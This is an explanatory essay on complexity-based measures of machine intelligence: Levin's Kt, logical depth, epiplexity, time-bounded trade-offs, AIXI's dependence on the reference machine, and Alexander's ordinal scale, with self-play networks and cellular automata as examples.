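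Counting the learned state favours the view that description size limits at least a machine's knowledge. However much it computes, a machine can't know a billion bits of unrelated facts if its description has only a million bits and it has nowhere to look them up. But this doesn't make description size a limit on skill, because AlphaZero's play improved enormously without any facts from outside.

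atroyn's argument against self-improvement seems stronger than it is because it switches between the two. The premise that a better predictor needs more bits is most plausible for the learned state, since knowing more about the world does take more bits. The bound on what a program can write applies to a machine that receives nothing from outside. A machine that keeps observing the world can have a short starting design and a learned state that grows for as long as it has room.

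For people who see a short description as a sign of intelligence, which machine seems more intelligent depends on which description they count. Choi's measure uses length as written, so every weight in the trained AlphaZero network counts against it. The training program is far shorter, and it can produce an expert at three different games. In Choi's terms, the trained network comes closer to knowing Go, while the training program, which can acquire new methods, comes closer to understanding it. But before training, when its description is still short, the network plays more or less at random.

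## Measures that count computing time as well as length

K is nearly the same for AlphaZero's trained weights as for the program that trains them, because it ignores the time that training takes. Real minds have to answer in limited time, so we may not learn much about them from a measure that leaves time out. Computer scientists have proposed several measures that include it.

### Levin's measure

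Leonid Levin's measure, Kt, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) gives the definition as

Kt(x) = min { |p| + log₂ t : program p prints x within t steps }

with the logarithm rounded up. The minimum covers all programs p and all times t, so an extra bit of length is worth having if it more than halves the running time.

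Using the logarithm of the time makes sense when searching for a program, because each extra bit of length doubles the number of programs to try, and doubling the time limit doubles the work of trying each one. Finding a program for x by exhaustive search therefore takes very roughly 2^Kt(x) steps.

*Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) points out that Kt, unlike K, is computable. A program can always contain x and print it, so Kt(x) is at most about the length of x plus the logarithm of that length. Only finitely many combinations of program and running time could do better, and a computer could in principle test them all. For a million-bit string, that might take around 2^1,000,000 steps, so in practice nobody can calculate its Kt exactly.

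Legg and Hutter suggested Kt as a possible replacement for K in the weights of their intelligence score, arguing that we wouldn't usually call a very short algorithm simple if it took an enormous time to run. The number-sequence test by Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado already uses Kt to measure each question's complexity. But Kt depends more on the reference machine than K does. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) explains that the invariance theorem carries over to Kt only if the machines can simulate each other in linear time. If one machine needs t² steps to simulate t steps of another, the logarithm of the running time doubles.

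The logarithm also means that time counts for very little. Even 10^120 steps, Lloyd's limit on how many the universe could have performed so far, add only 399 bits. *Semi-Countable Sets and their Application to Search Problems* (2019) concludes that nobody could observe the difference between K and Kt on the time scale of the universe, because the unknown constant from the reference machine hides it. A forum participant proposed adding the running time itself rather than its logarithm. Time would then dominate, since one second on an ordinary computer would count as much as about a billion bits of code.

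Another measure fixes a time limit in advance and counts only the length of the shortest program that prints x within it. This avoids the need for a rule for weighing steps against bits, but somebody has to choose the limit. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) uses both this measure and Levin's.

### Logical depth

The physicist Charles Bennett measured computing time separately from length. His measure, the logical depth of a string, is the running time of the fastest program that prints it and is at most s bits longer than the shortest one. He explains the idea in *what increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012). Organised objects in nature contain evidence of a long history. If the shortest program is the most plausible explanation of an object, that program's running time is the number of steps in the object's most plausible history.

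The allowance of s bits keeps the depth stable. Suppose the shortest program for x takes a trillion steps, but another program, three bits longer, takes a thousand. If only the shortest program counted, a small change to x or to the reference machine could make the second program the shortest and cut the depth from a trillion steps to about a thousand.

We can compare a million coin flips, a million digits of pi, and the weights of a network that learned a game by playing against itself. The network is the one from the earlier example, with 50 million weights and a training program of 10 million bits, and we assume that training takes 10^22 steps.

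| Object | Length as written | K | Bits that Kt adds for time | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 1 million bits | about 1 million bits | 20 | about a million steps |
| Digits of pi | 3.3 million bits | perhaps a thousand bits | about 40 | up to about 10^12 steps |
| Self-play weights | 1.6 billion bits | at most 10 million bits | about 73 | about 10^22 steps, if there is no shortcut |

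Kt ranks the three objects in the same order as K, and 10^22 steps of training add less to Kt than ten typed characters would. Depth separates the objects much more clearly. The coin flips are shallow because the quickest way to produce them is to copy them out. The figure for pi assumes a simple method whose running time grows as the square of the number of digits. Faster methods need more code, so they count only if s is large enough. Before training, the network's weights come from a pseudo-random generator and are shallow too, so their later depth comes from the training.

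But depth also rises with pointless work. If a program starts with a million zeros and scrambles them 10^15 times by a fixed rule, the result is useless but probably very deep, unless a shortcut exists. A network trained for 10^22 steps to lose at chess would be as deep as one trained to win. Nobody can be sure of an object's depth either, because an undiscovered short program might produce it quickly.

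### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

A pseudo-random generator can stretch a 256-bit seed into a million bits that look like coin flips. Both K and Kt are low because the generator and the seed reproduce the string quickly. Yet someone who sees the string without the seed can't predict the next bit better than by guessing. Finzi and colleagues wanted a measure that classifies such a string as random and also separates randomness from structure somebody could learn.

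They consider programs that assign a probability to every possible value of some data X. Each program must do this, and be able to generate samples, within T steps. The best program, P\*, is the one that minimises its own length plus the expected number of bits it takes to record the data using its probabilities:

P\* = the program P that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

S_T(X) = |P\*|

H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P\*(X)]

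S_T is the epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with T steps can learn from the data. H_T is the time-bounded entropy, the amount of information that remains unpredictable to that observer. A million coin flips have a time-bounded entropy of about a million bits and almost no epiplexity, since no program predicts them better than one that treats every string as equally likely. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has very little of either.

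Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure pseudo-random generator has nearly the same values on these measures as real coin flips, for every observer whose running time is at most polynomial in the length of the data. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved. Under a similar assumption, they prove that some data have an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length. This guarantee is weak, since the base-2 logarithm of a trillion is only about 40, and they acknowledge that it falls far short of the growth they estimate for some natural data.

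The definition accounts for AlphaZero fairly well. Someone with unlimited time could predict its games from the short training program alone. If the time limit T is much shorter than training, that program is too slow to qualify. A program that runs within the limit and still predicts the games well probably has to contain knowledge of openings and tactics, which makes it much longer.

### Estimating epiplexity from a training curve

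Nobody can search through all programs for P\*, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks. Counting every bit in a network's weights would overstate what it has learned, especially if a large network has seen little data, so they instead estimate the length of a description of the training.

Suppose a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first piece of data using the network's predictions, then both train their networks on that piece. They do the same with the next piece, and so on. By the end, the receiver has both the data and the trained network, although the sender never transmitted any weights. To estimate the network's share of the message, Finzi and colleagues subtract the number of bits the same data would take using the final network's predictions:

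|P| ≈ Σ (log₂ 1/P_i(Z_i) − log₂ 1/P_M(Z_i))

Z_i is the ith piece of data, P_i is the network just before it trains on that piece, and P_M is the final network. On a graph of prediction error during training, this sum is the area between the curve and its final level. If the error falls steadily from 10 bits a token to 4 over a million tokens and then stays there, the area is half of 6 × 1,000,000, or 3 million bits. The area is zero for pure noise, because the curve never falls, and small for a very simple pattern, because the curve falls almost at once.

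They repeat this for networks of different sizes and amounts of training, and keep the combination with the shortest total description that fits the computing budget. For N parameters, D training tokens and M test tokens, the computing takes about 6ND + 2NM operations.

The subtraction isn't rigorous because both quantities are upper bounds, and the difference between two upper bounds needn't be a bound on anything. A second method avoids this by training a student network on text sampled from a teacher network. The code length added at each step is roughly the difference between the two networks' predictions, so the procedure gives an actual code for the student with a known running time. The second method is typically 2 to 10 times slower than the first. The first usually gives estimates several times larger, but both methods rank datasets by structure in mostly the same order.

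### Rules 15, 30 and 54

Finzi and colleagues used elementary cellular automata to test whether computation can create structure. These are rows of cells, each containing 0 or 1, in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, so eight bits specify a rule and there are 256 possible rules. The researchers filled rows of 64 cells at random, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first.

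Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. After 48 steps the reversals cancel, and the original pattern has moved 48 places to the right. The models learned this almost immediately, so the estimates of both epiplexity and entropy were low. With rule 30, the prediction error never fell, which gave maximal entropy and no epiplexity. With rule 54, the error kept falling slowly as training continued, which gave moderate entropy and high epiplexity.

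K can't explain these differences. Each rule takes eight bits, and the first row and the rule determine the final row, so the non-growth bound allows almost no new information in any of the three cases. Finzi and colleagues show that time-bounded information has a similar bound only when a short, fast program can undo the computation. Moving the pattern back undoes Rule 15, but a pseudo-random generator isn't easy to undo, and they prove that it can raise time-bounded entropy from the length of the seed to nearly the length of the output. They suggest that people who make artificial training data avoid transformations that are easy to reverse.

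The results depend on the kind of network as well as on the amount of computing. An ordinary program could compute any of the final rows exactly in about 3,000 steps (48 updates of 64 cells). By the formal definition, an observer with even a modest time limit would therefore find almost no entropy or epiplexity in any of the three datasets. The experiment instead measured what language models learn when they have to give the final row directly.

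Another experiment with rule 54 supports this reading. Finzi and colleagues compared a model that predicted the final row directly with one that could write out the rows in between. With little computing, the direct model did better, and its epiplexity grew as it trained. It had probably learned to recognise patterns that move along the row and what happens when they collide. Beyond a certain amount of computing, the model that could write out the rows suddenly did better, and both the total description and the epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because it had learned the short rule and applied it repeatedly. So a predictor can need a longer description when it has less computing. The researchers expect this reversal to be rare, and think that more computing usually reveals more structure in natural data.

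Epiplexity also depends on the order of the data. The researchers trained one model on chess games with the moves first and the final position second, and another on the same games with the position first. Working out the moves from the position is harder, and both entropy and epiplexity were higher in that order. After some further training, the two models solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the one that had seen the position first was clearly better at judging which side was ahead. Among ordinary text, chess games and small photographs, the text had the most epiplexity and the photographs the least. Over 99% of the information in the photographs was random.

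Epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns from data, not how intelligent the model is. Finzi and colleagues stress that a model can learn a lot of structure that is irrelevant to a particular task. On rule 54, the model that predicted better at high compute budgets had the lower epiplexity.

### Drawing the curve for real systems

Salamon's k(x, y), the smallest description size that reaches ability x on computing budget y, treats length and computing as separate quantities. For a fixed ability, k is a curve that never rises as the budget grows. Lookup tables lie near one end, with very long descriptions and quick answers, and exhaustive searches lie near the other, with short descriptions and slow answers. The self-play example gives two rough upper bounds on k for the same strength of play. The training program needs only 10 million bits but takes 10^22 steps before its first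 move, while the trained network needs 1.6 billion bits and can start playing at once.

Levin's measure reduces such a trade-off to one number. It favours the training program, because storing the weights adds 1.59 billion bits of length and lowers the logarithm of the running time by only about 40 bits. Most chess players would choose the stored weights. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* describes a family of measures that weigh length against the logarithm of time differently, and each could favour a different point on the curve.

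Wan (2025), in *Unifying Two Types of Scaling Laws*, argues that larger language models and longer reasoning both help because they increase the number of steps a model carries out. But a larger model also has a longer description because it has more parameters, whereas longer reasoning adds steps without changing the stored model. Wan's argument is theoretical and preliminary, and part of it assumes arithmetic with unlimited precision.

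*The Value of a Prompt* (2026) applies Levin's rule, which counts each doubling of computing time as one bit of length, to a model's reasoning. It takes the number of bits needed to specify an answer after the model has thought for some number of tokens, and adds the logarithm of the computation those tokens used. If each token counts as one unit of computation, a thousand tokens of thinking add about 10 bits. The thinking lowers the total if it makes the right answer more than about a thousand times as likely.

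To plot k(x, y) for real systems, researchers would first have to fix a test and a passing score, with new questions each time so that stored answers don't help. They would have to count everything a system relies on, including code, weights, puzzle lists and any reference works it consults, and compress it all until the score began to drop. They would also have to measure the steps and memory used for each answer, and decide whether to include training. CompressARC trains separately on every puzzle, so its training clearly counts as part of the computation for each answer. TRM does most of its training once, so the amount of training computation per answer depends on how many puzzles it goes on to solve.

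The shortest known system that passes on each budget would then give one point, which is only an upper bound because somebody might find a shorter program later. Unlike K, k(x, y) is computable if the budget is finite and the test is computable. But the obvious method is to test every program, and there are about 2^1000 programs of even 1,000 bits. The ARC-AGI-1 scores give a few points, at different levels of ability and on different budgets.

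### Legg's bound with time included

Legg's lower bound also holds for measures that include computing time, so complex predictors are still needed. For an infinite sequence, he counts the time needed to produce the next symbol.

Under K, a predictor can meet the requirement only by being long, but under a measure that also counts computing time, a short predictor can have high complexity because it is slow, as Legg's own short predictor is. The theorem then implies that a very general predictor must be long or slow, so it allows a short one only if it takes a long time to run.

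### Rankings that depend on the reference machine

The choice of reference machine can distort universal measures of ability much more than it distorts K. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show this for AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which gives more weight to environments with shorter descriptions on its reference machine. For any fixed policy, such as doing nothing, they construct a reference machine that makes AIXI follow it.

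The machine gives a very short description to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. Suppose AIXI starts out about 99% sure it is in this environment. It then expects a reward of at most about 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, if it departs from the policy, so it follows the policy as long as it expects more than that from doing so. While it follows the policy, its observations are equally likely whether or not a departure would end all reward, so it never learns that a departure would not.

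In one of their examples, AIXI has to predict bits and sticks to a policy that gets only every third one right, which is worse than guessing at random. With an ordinary reference machine, such an agent's Legg-Hutter score can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. With the rigged machine, an agent that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum, so a tiny program would reach almost any attainable level. On this score, k(x, y) therefore also depends on the machine.

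The invariance theorem doesn't prevent this, although the two machines may be close by its standard. With a threshold of 0.01, programs for the ordinary machine need only 7 extra bits to run on the rigged one, and programs for the rigged machine need few extra bits to run on the ordinary one if the policy is simple. In pure prediction, a constant number of extra bits adds only a limited number of errors, but an agent that must act can miss out on rewards forever because of a belief it never tests. Forcing the agent to explore helps, but exploration is dangerous in some environments.

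Leike and Hutter regard their machines as unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to find a definition by looking at how easily universal machines simulate each other, but the average he needed does not exist. Limiting computing time doesn't solve the problem either. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a choice of prior that stops AIXItl, the time-limited version of AIXI, from taking any action. Scores on specific tasks, such as chess or a set of puzzles, leave much less room for this kind of manipulation, though they measure something narrower.

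### Alexander's ordinals

In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Samuel Alexander objects to using whole numbers as a scale of intelligence. If K measures intelligence, an endless series of agents, each significantly more intelligent than the one before, must eventually overtake every other agent. This is only because whole numbers that keep rising pass every limit, which has nothing to do with intelligence. Alexander thinks there could be an agent that such a series never overtakes. A master agent with unlimited time might design better and better agents forever, while deliberately keeping each one less intelligent than itself. The same objection applies to Kt and logical depth, which are also whole numbers.

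His alternative uses ordinals, which continue the whole numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, the first ordinal larger than all of them, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Programs can name ordinals. A program that stops without printing anything names 0, and a program that prints only programs that name ordinals names the smallest ordinal larger than all of those. So a program that prints only a name for 0 names 1, and one that prints names for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever names ω. An agent's intelligence is the smallest ordinal larger than every ordinal for which it knows a valid name. The master agent could then have intelligence ω and its creations 1, 2, 3 and so on, rising forever without reaching ω.

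Alexander proves that if agent A knows agent B's code and knows that B believes only truths, then A has the higher ordinal. A can describe a program that prints every name B knows to be valid, and that program names an ordinal beyond all of B's. He takes this as evidence against an intelligence explosion, since a machine that designs another would presumably know the new machine's code and know that it believes only truths. A sequence of ordinals can't decrease forever, so no endless series of agents could each know this much about the next.

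A designer can know every line of a program without knowing that it never asserts a falsehood, and Alexander notes that the argument would not apply to two designers who hide parts of the code from each other. His agents are also very unlike real machines. They list theorems forever in isolation, and the scale counts every ordinal they would ever name. A successor that reached the same theorems a million times faster would have the same ordinal, so his scale leaves out computing time, as K does.
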